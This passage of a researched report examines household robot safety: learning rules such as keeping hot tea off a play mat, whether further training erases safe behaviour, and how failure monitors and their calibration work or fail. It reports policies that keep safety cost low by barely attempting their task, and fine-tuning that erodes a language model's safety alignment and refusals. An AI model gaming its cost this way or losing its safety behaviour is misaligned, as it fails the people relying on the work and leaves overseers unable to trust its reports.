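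To avoid hand-designed forms and shapes, Tabbara and colleagues trained a single filter that takes the rule as text. In a simulated pick-and-place task using camera images, the filter reduced collisions with the named objects from 76% to 46% of 50 scenes, but task success fell from 100% to 40%. In another test, the collision rate was 26% with familiar objects and 52% with unfamiliar ones. These rates are far too high for a robot carrying hot tea near a baby. The team also tested whether eleven vision-language models could recognise violations in images, and the best recognised only 56.4% of the failures.

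### Learning rules from corrections and demonstrations

People often show a rule without stating it. Suppose someone with no reason to avoid the mat would walk across it half the time. The chance that a parent carrying tea would then happen to go around it on five trips in a row is 1 in 32. The detours suggest a rule, but the robot can't tell from them whether the reason is the heat, the liquid or the toys on the mat that week. If the parent also walks across the mat with folded laundry, the robot has evidence that the rule depends on what the person is carrying.

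This kind of inference is attractive because nobody has to demonstrate dangerous actions, such as spilling tea on a baby. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) shows how to learn a collision-avoidance constraint for a quadcopter without unsafe examples. The weakness is that demonstrators aren't always careful. In *Learning Safe Policy from Human Demonstrations to Support Robot-Assisted Aging-in-Place*, Begum, Arthanat and LaRoche want carers to train robots for older people. They warn that users make mistakes when demonstrating and that even a dozen demonstrations may be too many to ask for. They list extracting the safety constraints people naturally put into demonstrations as an unsolved problem.

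A correction gives even less information. If a parent grabs the arm as it reaches the edge of the mat, the robot learns that something was wrong at that point, but not how far the forbidden region extends. The robot could propose a rule and ask the parent to confirm it. A picture can also convey the rule. In a test where a real arm swept small objects with a brush, *AnySafe* took its constraint from an image showing where the objects must not end up.

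### Keeping the rules in an editable memory

A robot can also store the rule as text and leave its network unchanged. *CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) pairs a frozen VLA with a language-model planner that reads stored notes before each task. The notes separate lasting prohibitions from temporary preferences, so "I don't want meat today" should not be treated as a permanent dietary rule. When a user's profile changed from vegetarian to non-vegetarian, the same sandwich request produced ham and lettuce instead of lettuce alone.

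Parents could read such a file, correct it or delete a line. Since nothing is retrained, adding the play-mat rule can't make the robot forget about pan handles. The rule can still work after a software update, but only if the new version recognises the mat, so the maker would need to check stored rules each time.

A note that a planner reads is weaker than a region that a filter enforces, because the planner may misread the note or fail to follow it. The filter in *CarryOn* helped cut constraint violations in simulation from 52.6% of episodes for the VLA alone to 6.1%, but that result concerns unwanted contact and doesn't test household rules. *CarryOn*'s planner also applies only the profile of the person making the request, so the robot may not follow the mother's play-mat rule when the grandfather asks for tea. A rule that protects the baby has to apply to everyone's requests.

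A planner can also miss a relevant rule when the list is long. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) gives its planner the two stored rules that best match the scene. If two rules about kettles match better, the planner won't receive the one about the mat. In *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026), a small model selects the rules that apply, and a reviewer validates feedback before the system learns from it. That system also updates some of its models, so it loses part of the benefit of leaving the networks unchanged.

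Designers should also keep the parents' original words. *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* (2026) cites earlier work in which a language model accumulated errors as it repeatedly rewrote its memory, while keeping the original records worked about as well as any form of summary. After enough rewriting, "never carry hot drinks over the play mat" could become "take care with drinks near the mat", which would let the robot carry hot drinks over the mat.

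### LiSA: turning failure reports into rules

An owner may report only that the robot did something wrong. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, May 2026) describes a way to turn such reports into reusable rules. The system is a guardrail, a program that allows or refuses an AI agent's actions, such as sharing private information. The guardrail's memory of rules changes, but the underlying model stays fixed. The tests used software agents, not robots.

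At the end of each day, a language model turns newly reported mistakes into at most three broad rules, and a program merges rules that are nearly the same. When similar cases have conflicting labels, LiSA adds narrower rules for them. For example, a parent might object to an open mug over the mat but allow a sealed bottle, so a broad rule about drinks would be wrong for one of them.

Before LiSA uses a broad rule, it considers how many reports support the rule (*s*) and how many contradict it (*c*). It treats the rule's reliability θ, the probability that it will be right next time, as unknown. If every value of θ is equally likely at first, then after the reports

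θ ~ Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *c*).

LiSA uses a broad rule only if the 5th percentile of this distribution is at least 0.55. With no contradictions, the percentile after *s* supporting reports is 0.05^(1/(*s* + 1)), which gives 0.22 after one report, 0.549 after four and 0.61 after five. A broad rule therefore needs five supporting reports, or about seven if one report contradicts it. The narrower rules don't have to pass this test, and LiSA shows them to the model with their counts.

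Kim and colleagues simulated five or ten days of use on three sets of test cases, then reversed some of the reported labels. The scores below are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on actions that should be allowed and actions that should be refused, with 1 being a perfect score.

| Method | Correct reports | 10% of labels flipped | 20% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed guardrail, no memory | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
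| Stored past cases (Synapse) | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| Broad rules only (ReasoningBank) | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

With 20% of labels flipped, LiSA still did much better than the fixed guardrail. The evidence test accounts for much of this advantage. At that noise level, the score fell to 0.854 without the test and was 0.883 when a test based only on the percentage of supporting reports replaced it. When the reports were correct, removing the evidence test made little difference, but removing the narrower rules reduced the score to 0.931.

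The labels were flipped randomly and independently, but a family may repeat the same mistake. A father who dislikes waiting for his tea may make the same mistaken complaint every day, and five complaints would be enough to pass the test. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real reports may be correlated or systematically wrong. A robot would also have to recognise the mug and the mat to use the rule, and these text-based experiments didn't involve cameras or movement.

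### How the play-mat rule can go wrong

The robot may interpret the rule too broadly. When Santos and colleagues described the gym area as an "exercise station", the forbidden region was about four times as large as it should have been. For a play mat of 2.25 square metres, that would be about 9 square metres, enough to block much of a living room. The robot may also apply the rule to the wrong things, treating iced water as a hot drink or a yoga mat as a play mat. An owner who keeps having to wait for tea may delete the whole rule, and a detour around the forbidden region may take the robot past something more dangerous, such as the top of the stairs.

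A rule that is too narrow is harder to notice. With the more specific phrase "floormat and weights", the forbidden region was only 83% of the correct size. Even a perfect outline of the mat would be too small for hot tea. If a mug spills from 1 metre up while the robot is moving at 0.8 metres per second, the tea takes about 0.45 seconds to fall and travels 36 centimetres forwards. The region needs at least that much margin, plus an allowance for splashing. The wording of a rule can also be too narrow, as when "hot drinks" leaves out soup.

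Mistaken reports can produce either kind of error. For example, if the dog knocks over a mug and a parent blames the robot, the robot may start avoiding a good route. Tsai and colleagues propose recording who set each rule, because a homeowner's restriction, a guest's request and a model's guess shouldn't have the same authority. If the robot stores each rule's source and the original report, a parent can correct the mistake without erasing the rest of the robot's memory.

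Months later, the family gives the mat away. Santos and colleagues' method only adds forbidden regions, so the robot would keep walking around an empty patch of floor. *CarryOn* requires the planner to update its notes when it finds an object's remembered location empty. CORE counts how often each patch of floor has looked safe or unsafe, so new observations can gradually outweigh old ones. If CORE required at least half the observations to be safe, a patch with 900 unsafe observations would need 900 safe ones to reopen.

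It is better to store the rule separately from the mat's location. If the mat moves to the nursery, the forbidden region should move with it. If the family puts the mat away each evening, the region can disappear overnight, but the robot must still have the rule in the morning. The robot also needs evidence that the mat is gone, because a blanket may be hiding it. Tsai and colleagues propose that a restriction stay in force until the robot verifies that it no longer applies or an authorised person changes it.

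### Why loosening a rule should be harder than tightening it

A robot that wrongly learns "don't carry tea over the mat" will usually just take a longer route, but one that wrongly learns "it's fine to carry tea over the mat" could scald a baby. Designers therefore have good reason to let a new prohibition take effect at once and to require confirmation before removing one. LiSA's requirement of five reports would make little sense for the original rule, because the household might have to report five spills before the robot adopted it.

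LiSA allows separate thresholds for rules that forbid actions and rules that permit them, although Kim and colleagues haven't shown how well this works in practice. One report would be enough to create a prohibition with a threshold of 0.2, while a permission with a threshold of 0.9 would need 28 supporting reports and no contradicting ones.

A high threshold for loosening a rule isn't enough if the robot only counts complaints. A detour can annoy someone ten times a week, while the accident it prevents might happen once in several years, so most of the feedback will favour loosening the rule. A month without spills is weak evidence that the rule is unnecessary, because the rule may be the reason there were none. The EU machinery regulation also limits changes to safety settings that could create a hazard, so the manufacturer may set some limits that parents can't remove.

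Tightening a rule also needs some checking, because the new rule can leave the robot with nowhere safe to put a full mug, just as a robot ordered out of the kitchen may have nowhere safe to put a pan of boiling water. The robot should then ask for help. When a parent wants an exception, the robot can limit it, for instance by allowing a sealed flask over the mat that afternoon and restoring the full rule in the evening.

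## Does further training erase safe behaviour?

Much of the disagreement between the four approaches depends on whether a robot that turns pan handles inward still does so after training on a few hundred examples of loading a dishwasher. If it nearly always does, a maker can let robots learn at home and check them occasionally. If it often doesn't, the robot's safety is unknown after each round of training, and the maker has to test it thoroughly before anyone uses it. Local rules stored as text largely avoid the problem, since adding one changes no weights. A safety filter makes the problem less urgent for hazards that someone has defined. For everything else, the answer has to come from experiments, and few of them measure safety.

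### Violations during learning

Coursey and colleagues ran the most direct test, in April 2026. They tested eight learning algorithms on three simulated benchmarks, with five random seeds for each, but one algorithm, experience replay, ran out of memory on two of the benchmarks. In the first benchmark, a two-legged running robot called the half-cheetah loses its back leg, gets it back and later loses the front one, with a change every million time steps. It earns reward for speed, and every step above 3.2 metres per second adds 1 to its cost. The second benchmark does the same with a four-legged robot, the ant. In the third, an arm turns off a tap, presses a button and closes a drawer, then does all three again, while a coffee mug stands between the arm and its goal. The cost is the mug's tilt in degrees at every step, so a mug that falls early in an attempt adds more to the total than one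 that falls late.

The table gives results for four of the algorithms. Ordinary learning is PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that ignores cost. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) is designed to keep the expected cost under a limit but has no specific mechanism to prevent forgetting. Safe EWC, which Coursey and colleagues devised, subtracts five times the cost from the reward and applies the EWC penalty for changing important weights.

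| Method | Total cost, half-cheetah | Total cost, ant | Total cost, mug tasks | Success, mug tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 7,368 | 9,181 | 112,210 | 89% |
| EWC alone | 6,423 | 11,062 | 130,253 | 88% |
| CPO | 496 | 886 | 68,818 | 85% |
| Safe EWC | 393 | 312 | 25,014 | 14% |

EWC alone hardly helped. On the half-cheetah, its cost was 13% lower than that of ordinary learning, which is well within the variation between runs, and on the other two benchmarks its cost was higher. This is probably because EWC protects whatever the policy did before, and these policies had learned to speed. The ant, for example, ran better with EWC but also broke the speed limit more.

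Safe EWC cut the half-cheetah's cost by 95%. A step at 3.3 metres per second earns roughly 3.3 points for speed and loses 5 for the violation, so speeding results in a net loss. It is unclear how much EWC contributed to the lower cost, because Coursey and colleagues didn't test the same reward penalty without it. CPO, which doesn't use EWC, had a cost almost as low. The penalty probably accounts for most of the safety improvement, while EWC helped the robot keep its skill. When it returned to an earlier condition, the half-cheetah had lost about 18% of its earlier gains in reward with Safe EWC and 59% with CPO.

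In a side experiment, the researchers moved the penalty from the reward to the error that training minimises, and the cost went back up to 6,423. They suggest that the penalty was too weak compared with the other terms. But every figure they give for this version is identical, down to the decimal, to the figure for EWC alone, so the penalty probably had no effect on the weights. That would happen if the recorded cost entered the calculation as a constant. A robot maker could make the same mistake and wrongly believe that its training included a working safety penalty.

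On the mug tasks, Safe EWC succeeded only 14% of the time. CPO succeeded 85% of the time, but its safety cost was nearly three times as high. Safe EWC takes 450 points off the reward for every step that a mug lies on its side, so the arm may have learned to stay away from the mug. Another algorithm, CPPO-PID, had an even lower cost but succeeded only 1% of the time. An arm can keep its cost low by not attempting the task. The results also varied widely around these averages. With ordinary learning, the standard deviation of the cost was more than twice the mean.

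### Why violations jump when the task changes

These totals count violations while the robot is learning, which matter a great deal in someone's kitchen but hardly at all in a simulator. They don't measure how the robot treats an old hazard after it has learned something new. The forgetting scores don't either, because they cover only reward and task success. The violations recorded around each change of task are the best evidence of how it does.

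When the arm switched from the tap to the button, CPO's cost rose sharply, although the rule about the mug hadn't changed. The arm may have learned movements that reach the tap and happen to miss the mug, plus an estimate of which movements are risky based on those it has tried, rather than a general rule against tipping the mug. A new goal moves the arm along paths where that estimate is poor, and the error shows up when the arm hits the mug.

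The first jump in cost may not be due to forgetting, since the arm had never trained to press the button with a mug in the way. But the cost jumped again when the arm returned to the button after training on the drawer and the tap. By then it had trained for two million steps with the button and the mug, so it had probably forgotten some of what it had learned. Coursey and colleagues conclude that CPO forgets to respect the constraint when the reward changes. The cost did not spike this way under Safe EWC, but that arm succeeded so seldom that it may rarely have gone near the mug.

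If household robots behave like this, the first hours of practising a new chore will be especially dangerous, even around hazards that the robot handled well the day before. But the benchmarks differ from a home. Their robots lose legs suddenly, whereas most wear is gradual. The algorithms also receive a signal exactly when the task changes, which a robot in a home would not get.

### How much VLAs forget

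The policies in those benchmarks were small networks that started from random weights. The knowledge a VLA gains in pretraining might protect it from forgetting. In March 2026, *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* tested two VLAs, π0 and GR00T N1.5, on LIBERO, a collection of simulated manipulation tasks. It trained the models on the tasks one after another and measured how far the success rate on earlier tasks fell.

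When the VLAs could replay 20% of the old data, they forgot almost nothing. With 2%, they lost about 10 to 20 percentage points, compared with 40 to 50 for small networks without pretraining. With 0.2%, all the models forgot nearly everything. Without any replay, the VLAs lost between 56 and 76 points, so they no longer showed the resistance to forgetting described in the paper's title. EWC barely helped, with losses between 54 and 77 points.

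Some of the skills that seemed lost were still there, and a little further training on an old task quickly restored them. This would help a maker that notices its robots have stopped turning pan handles inward and still has the right examples to retrain them. Until someone notices, though, families using the robots are at risk.

Two months later, *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* reported a similar experiment on real robot arms. The researchers recorded 4,000 demonstrations of ten tasks, such as stacking bowls, hanging up a cup and folding a T-shirt, and used them to train π0.5. They scored each task from 0 to 100, with partial credit for completing some of the steps.

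| Training method | Average score, five single-arm tasks | Average score, five two-arm tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each task | 86.9 | 88.0 |
| All five tasks together | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| One task after another | 31.4 | 38.3 |
| One task after another, with replay | 97.2 | 97.2 |

The score of 31.4 overstates how well plain sequential training worked, because it includes the task the model had just learned. The average for the four earlier tasks was 18, and the score for hanging up the cup was zero.

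The two papers' main results are similar, although they sound as if they disagree. In both, plain sequential training did severe damage, and a small amount of replay prevented most of it. On the real arms, a memory of ten recordings shared among all the earlier tasks, equal to 2% of one task's 500 recordings, was enough to stop the average loss. With the smallest memory, which works out at one recording per earlier task, the average loss was 9 points, compared with 81 without replay.

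The researchers who used real arms nevertheless argue that simulations hide much of the problem. LIBERO's tasks resemble one another, so practising one may help to preserve the rest. Developers often include such benchmarks in pretraining data, so a model that seems to retain a skill may just be recalling it from pretraining. Earlier studies also calculated the scale of the robot's movements in advance from all the tasks, including those it had not yet encountered. Nobody could do this for a robot in a home.

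Changing the scale of a robot's movements can directly affect safety. A VLA's network typically outputs numbers between about −1 and 1, and software converts them into movements using the range of movements in the training data. If the range for a joint is −2 to 2 degrees per step, an output of 0.5 means 1 degree. If a new chore involves larger movements and the range becomes −4 to 4, the same output means 2 degrees. The joint then moves twice as fast, although no weight has changed, and a robot that had learned to creep past a toddler might hurry past instead. *FAN* (Hong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) recommends setting a permanent range from eight recordings that cover the robot's expected movements. This method had the best task scores of the five compared on real arms. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that changes to a robot's learned control settings can also affect safety, even if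 the controller's structure stays the same.

On the real arms, alternating one-arm and two-arm tasks also damaged the model's two-arm skills, because during the one-arm tasks it learned to keep the other arm still. The researchers fixed this by replaying more old recordings and favouring those that used two arms. The same thing could happen to a safety habit that isn't needed in the new recordings, such as waiting at doorways.

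### Why these scores don't measure safety

Neither VLA experiment reported safety separately. The success rate on LIBERO measures how often the robot finished the task, but not what it hit on the way. On the real arms, the researchers deducted half a point from the four-point task score if the robot knocked over a cola can. A robot that knocked over one can but got both into the box would score 87.5%, while a robot that knocked over neither but failed to place the second would score 75%.

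A model could therefore lose much of its safe behaviour while keeping nearly all its skill. *Continual Policy Consolidation for Lifelong Robot Learning* (2026) reports average forgetting below 5% in simulation, but acknowledges that a limited replay memory may miss rare or safety-critical situations.

### New skills and new violations

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ManiGuard*, wrote formal safety rules, such as closing a jar before lifting it, for 200 simulated household tasks. They then fine-tuned three VLAs on demonstrations that obeyed the rules. This training seems to have made two of the three models less safe. The share of attempts with a violation rose from 16.7% to 23.8% for π0 and from 16.8% to 37.3% for SmolVLA, but fell from 22.3% to 17.5% for π0.5.

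The models had mainly become more active. Before the training, π0.5 touched a relevant object in 41% of attempts and broke a rule in 54% of those, or about 22% of all attempts. Afterwards it touched something in 84% of attempts and broke a rule in 21% of those, or about 18% overall. The other two models also broke rules less often once they had touched something, but they touched things so much more often that their totals rose. Testers should therefore look only at the attempts in which a robot acted when judging whether training has damaged its caution, but count every violation when judging whether the kitchen has become more dangerous.

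In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) created pairs of tasks that require the same movement but differ in safety, such as placing a power bank on a tray or on a cooktop. They trained four VLAs only on the safe versions, and as the models got better at those, they also got better at the dangerous ones. After this training, π0 completed 46% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the dangerous ones on a real Franka arm. When the task was handing something to a baby, represented by a soft mannequin, it completed the dangerous version in 82% of trials.

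The researchers then mixed in an equal number of examples in which the robot received a dangerous instruction, began to move and backed off. Dangerous completions on the real arm fell to 0.4%, while safe completions stayed at about 47%. In simulation, most of the remaining failures were in pairs whose safe and dangerous versions looked and sounded almost alike.

Strictly speaking, this isn't forgetting, because Chen and colleagues didn't show that π0 would have refused the dangerous tasks before the training. A robot can't hand a knife to a baby until it can pick one up. They suggest that training on actions may suppress or bypass the underlying model's knowledge of hazards, but that knowledge may also never have influenced the robot's movements. Either way, each new skill can have dangerous uses. Perfectly preserving the robot's old behaviour wouldn't prevent them, because the robot had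 no old behaviour for the new skill.

### Evidence from models that only write text

Training a model on bad examples can damage its behaviour far beyond the subject of those examples. Gulati and Raval (2026) showed this in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* with Gemma3-4B, which takes images and text and replies in text. They trained it on 1,500 examples of racist answers to questions about photographs of faces. They then asked it 250 questions about unrelated photographs, and another AI model scored the worst of three answers to each question from 0 (harmless) to 100.

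The average score rose from 1.37 to 70.71. When only 10% of the training examples were harmful, it still reached 39.12. Further training on about 2,000 harmless examples lowered the score of 70.71 to 40.79, which repaired less than half of the damage.

The study gives some reason to worry about robots, because developers build VLAs on models of this kind. If a maker trains on recordings from homes, and some of the remote operators were careless, the damage might spread beyond the chores in those recordings. But Gemma3-4B controlled no robot, and its training data was deliberately harmful, unlike recordings of someone loading a dishwasher. Gulati and Raval also tested only one round of training at a time, on one fairly small model. Their results are a good reason to screen training data, but only weak evidence that training on ordinary chores would make a robot careless.

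The study is more directly useful for designing tests. With the smallest adapter, the model's average score was 1.19 on written questions but 39.12 on questions with images. (The paper gives the same score and margin of error for the mixture with 10% harmful data, so one of the two may be a mistake.) A maker that tested a new VLA only with written safety questions could miss a serious problem.

Language models can lose some of their safety training when they are trained further, even on harmless data. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes earlier experiments that found this loss. In one of them, the damage was greater when task training came after safety training than when it came before. A robot that learns new chores after delivery is trained in the more damaging order. One explanation for the loss is that a language model's safety training mostly affects the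 first few words of its answers, which later training can easily change. A robot's caution is spread over whole movements, so it may not have the same weakness.

The evidence from language models is also mixed. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that safety training may survive later training for helpfulness. According to *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), a model can still represent which requests are harmful while becoming less likely to refuse them. This resembles the dormant skills of the VLAs in simulation, which retained knowledge of behaviour they no longer showed.

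### Successive training on a physical robot

Researchers do not seem to have published an experiment that counts a VLA-controlled robot's safety violations before and after each of several successive updates. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* lists continuous learning among the field's future directions.

The closest experiment to a test of this question is the KUKA arm study by Josifovski and colleagues. Practising four targets in turn made the arm less safe when training aimed only for reward, even with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a method for reducing forgetting. This did not happen when training also limited safety violations.

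This matches the simulated results of Coursey and colleagues, and the agreement is useful evidence because the robots and tasks were so different. But the KUKA policy for this task had fewer than 5,000 weights, compared with about 2.7 billion for π0.5, and the arm's only safety rule limited how far two joints could turn.

### What would settle the question

Further training can erase safe behaviour, and makers should assume that plain sequential training will do so unless their tests show otherwise. Protecting old weights with EWC isn't enough. The best results came when the new training included safety, through a cost function or examples of what not to do. Replay may work equally well for safety habits, but so far the evidence for it comes from work on skills. Anisimov and colleagues can guarantee that a policy stays safe on its old task, but only in small grid games.

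This is a stronger argument against unsupervised learning at home than against retraining in general. A maker that retrains centrally can keep all its old recordings, add staged hazards and test the result. But it can't assume that retraining on everything at once is the safe choice, because that method scored lower than sequential training with replay on the real arms.

An experiment to settle this question would start with five VLA-controlled robots that reliably turn pan handles inward, wait at doorways and slow down near a child-sized dummy. Four would receive ten updates, each teaching an ordinary chore from recordings in which none of these situations occurs. Each of the four would use a different training method: plain sequential training, replay of random recordings, replay that always includes the hazards, or retraining on all the data. The fifth would do the same work without any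 updates, to distinguish forgetting from the effects of mechanical wear, such as worn brakes.

The researchers would stage each hazard before the first update, after the fifth and after the tenth. The safety filter would only record what it would have blocked, because intervening could hide changes in the policy. The researchers should also stage a hazard that appears in none of the recordings, such as the dummy in a wheelchair, to test whether the robot has kept a general habit of caution or slows down only in scenes it has rehearsed.

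About 140 trials per test would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 10%, at the usual 5% significance level. Each of the four hazards would need 11 tests, one at the start and two later for each of the five robots, so the experiment would need about 6,200 trials. That is roughly twice as many as Chen and colleagues ran on their Franka arm, so a well-funded laboratory could do it.

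If the robot stayed cautious under plain sequential training, much of the worry about forgetting would be exaggerated. If it stayed cautious only when training replayed recordings of the hazards, but also slowed down for the wheelchair, makers could let robots learn more freely as long as they protected those recordings. If it slowed down only in the scenes it had rehearsed, makers would have to identify and rehearse every important hazard, including those nobody has thought of yet.

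## Can monitoring detect a loss of safety in time?

Makers can't test for every hazard, so some robots will lose safe behaviour without failing a test, and monitors will have to detect the loss in people's homes. A monitor could do three jobs there. It could predict that the robot's current action will fail, which it must do within seconds. It could detect unfamiliar conditions, such as a walking frame in a hallway that never had one. This can take longer and often calls for a question to the owner instead of an emergency stop. It could also detect a slow decline in safety, which takes weeks or months of records. Researchers have worked mainly on predicting failures.

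### How a failure detector works

A failure detector repeatedly calculates a score while the robot moves and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. *SAFE* (2025) bases the score on a VLA's activations, the numbers its network computes on the way from camera images to movements. Activations from failing runs tend to resemble one another, even across tasks. A small extra network, trained on successful and failed runs, turns the activations into a score in less than a millisecond. In simulation, a failed run scored higher than a successful one about 81% of the time on familiar tasks and 78% on new ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

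*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) tests Sentinel, a monitor that compares a robot's successive plans, on policies smaller than VLAs. The policy plans several movements, carries out the first few and plans again, so consecutive plans overlap. If the robot had planned to pass a chair on the left and now plans to pass it on the right, the overlapping parts differ. Sentinel adds up these differences over the run.

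This check misses a robot that confidently puts a mug in the wrong place, so Sentinel also sends video to a vision-language model and asks whether the task is progressing. When a real robot pushed a chair, the combination caught all 10 failed runs and raised one false alarm in 10 successful runs. The model took 14 seconds on average to answer, long enough for Figure 03 to walk 17 metres. Agia and colleagues consider this delay acceptable because a robot that makes no progress is rarely an emergency, but it would be far too long if a robot were confidently carrying tea over a baby.

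Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, need no examples of failure. They fit a simple formula that estimates from a VLA's activations how much of the task remains. If *t* is the time elapsed and μ is the average length of a successful run, the score is

estimated share remaining − (1 − *t*/μ).

Suppose a chore normally takes 60 seconds. A robot with half of it left after 45 seconds scores 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, which means it is well behind schedule. In simulation, with thresholds that gave false alarms on 5% of successful runs, the detectors had caught these shares of the failures at each point in the run:

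| Detector | A quarter through | Halfway | Three quarters through | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Probes | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% |
| SAFE, without memory of earlier steps | 0% | 8% | 41% | 77% |
| SAFE, with memory of earlier steps | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% |

Even the best of these detectors missed about a quarter of the failures, and an alarm three quarters of the way through a run may come long after a failure such as a dropped mug.

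*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) was designed to give earlier warnings. It scores the current camera image and also predicts how the scene will change if the robot carries out its proposed movements. It raises an alarm if either the current or the predicted scene looks too much like a failure. In simulated tests with the VLA OpenVLA, the first alarm in a failed run came 33% of the way through on average, compared with 64% for SAFE, counting missed failures as 100%. With π0, however, ReAP was slightly slower than SAFE and about as accurate.

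None of these figures shows whether the alarm came before the mistake. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, measured this by having an AI model mark the moment in each video when the failure became apparent. They trained their detector, VLA-TuG, only on what came before that moment, so that it would learn to recognise a robot about to drop a mug rather than a mug already dropped. On simulated tasks that required a new skill, VLA-TuG caught 39% of failures in advance, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%, while SAFE caught 30%. On a real arm facing new tasks, VLA-TuG caught 26% and SAFE caught 25%.

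### Successful tasks and unsafe robots

These detectors predict whether the robot will fail at its task, not whether it is safe. A robot that cooks dinner but leaves a pan handle over the edge of the hob has succeeded at its task. Its run goes into the detector's training data as a good example, so the detector learns to give that behaviour a low failure score.

Progress Probes would be especially poor at detecting lost caution, because they raise an alarm only when a robot is slow. A robot that stops waiting at doorways gets ahead of schedule, which lowers its alarm score. A maker could improve detectors like SAFE and VLA-TuG by labelling unsafe runs as failures even when the robot finishes the chore, but someone would first have to recognise those runs as unsafe.

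An early alarm also helps only if the robot can respond safely. For a humanoid, the usual response is to stop and stand in a neutral position. CMU Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits* (September 2026) explains why even this can be dangerous, for example when the robot is on a slippery floor, near people or holding something. Researchers at CMU and Siemens built a monitor called PRISM that warns an operator when a humanoid may be unable to stop safely. They trained it in simulation, where they could study rare and dangerous states without breaking a robot. A home robot in a crowded kitchen would need this warning before it lifted a full pan, while it could still stop safely.

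### What conformal calibration guarantees

Many detectors set their threshold by conformal calibration, which uses past successful runs to limit false alarms on future ones. Suppose a maker records 19 successful dishwasher runs and notes the detector's highest score in each, and these peaks are 0.22, 0.24, 0.26 and so on, up to 0.58. To limit false alarms to 10% of successful runs, the maker multiplies 19 + 1 by 0.9, which gives 18, and uses the 18th lowest peak, 0.56, as the threshold.

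If the next successful run is like the others, its peak is equally likely to fall into any of the 20 gaps below, between and above the recorded peaks. Two of these gaps are above 0.56, so the chance of a false alarm is 2 in 20, or 10%. The method in *SAFE* lets the threshold vary during the run, but its guarantee has the same form. The guarantee is an average over many possible sets of calibration runs, so an unlucky set of 19 can give a worse threshold.

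Because this procedure uses no failed runs, it doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch any failures. A detector that produced random numbers could get a valid threshold from the same calibration, and would then catch about 10% of failures by chance.

Podolinsky and colleagues therefore also calibrated VLA-TuG with failed runs. Their method accepts a threshold only if the data support, with 90% confidence, both a limit on false alarms and a minimum share of failures caught in advance, and it provides no threshold if none passes. With false alarms limited to 20%, the highest minimum it could certify in at least half of 14 simulated experiments was 35% of failures. With a limit of 10%, it couldn't certify any useful minimum that often. The table compares three ways of calibrating the same detector with the 20% limit on false alarms.

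| Calibration | False alarms, familiar tasks | False alarms, new tasks | Caught in advance, familiar tasks | Caught in advance, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, fixed threshold | 19% | 37% | 73% | 62% |
| Conformal, varying threshold | 18% | 31% | 54% | 47% |
| Joint limits (7 of 14 experiments) | 10% | 16% | 58% | 37% |

On new tasks, both conformal methods had false alarm rates far above the 20% limit, because the new runs differed from the calibration runs. The joint method did better on average, but its false alarm rate still exceeded the limit in two of the seven experiments.

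Even a detector that stays within its false-alarm limit would be annoying at home. At 20 tasks a day, a 5% false-alarm rate means about one false alarm a day. In the simulated experiments, about 90% of alarms under the joint method were correct, but more than half of the runs used to build and test these detectors were failures. If only 1% of a home robot's tasks fail, a detector that catches 58% of failures and gives false alarms on 10% of successes will be right in only about one of every 18 alarms. Owners may start ignoring alarms even when a much larger share of them are correct.

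### Why an update can invalidate the threshold

The 19 dishwasher runs came from one version of the policy. Suppose the maker retrains the policy, which changes the activations and raises the highest score in every successful run by 0.1. The old threshold of 0.56 then produces an alarm in any run that would previously have peaked above 0.46. Seven of the 20 gaps are above 0.46, so the chance of a false alarm rises from 10% to 35%. If the scores fall by 0.1 instead, a failure that used to peak at 0.60 peaks at 0.50, and no alarm sounds.

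An update that makes the robot faster can also delay an alarm. Suppose an update cuts a chore from 60 seconds to 45, the robot gets stuck halfway, and a Progress Probe raises an alarm at scores above 0.1. The alarm comes after 27 seconds if the probe uses the correct 45-second schedule, but after 36 if it still uses the old 60-second one. ReAP depends less directly on the policy because it uses camera images and proposed movements instead of activations, but its training and calibration runs still come from a particular policy.

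The researchers tested each detector only with the policy it was built for, so they did not measure how badly an old detector performs after an update. A new VLA-TuG detector trains in about seven seconds, and labelling a failed run costs about one cent, but collecting enough failed runs is harder. Its calibration sets contained 92 to 120 failed runs each, and a robot that fails 1% of the time would need about 10,000 runs to produce 100. Even so, a maker should recalibrate the monitor for each new version of the policy.

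### Unfamiliar conditions

A robot can still succeed in unfamiliar conditions, so a detector that treats anything unfamiliar as dangerous can raise false alarms. Agia and colleagues tested this in a simulated task where two robots closed boxes of unusual sizes. The policy succeeded in 41% of runs. Three detectors that measured how different the scene looked from earlier ones raised a false alarm in every successful run, while Sentinel's comparison of successive plans raised one in only 7% of them. A home robot with a detector based on appearance might raise an alarm every day after the family bought a new sofa.

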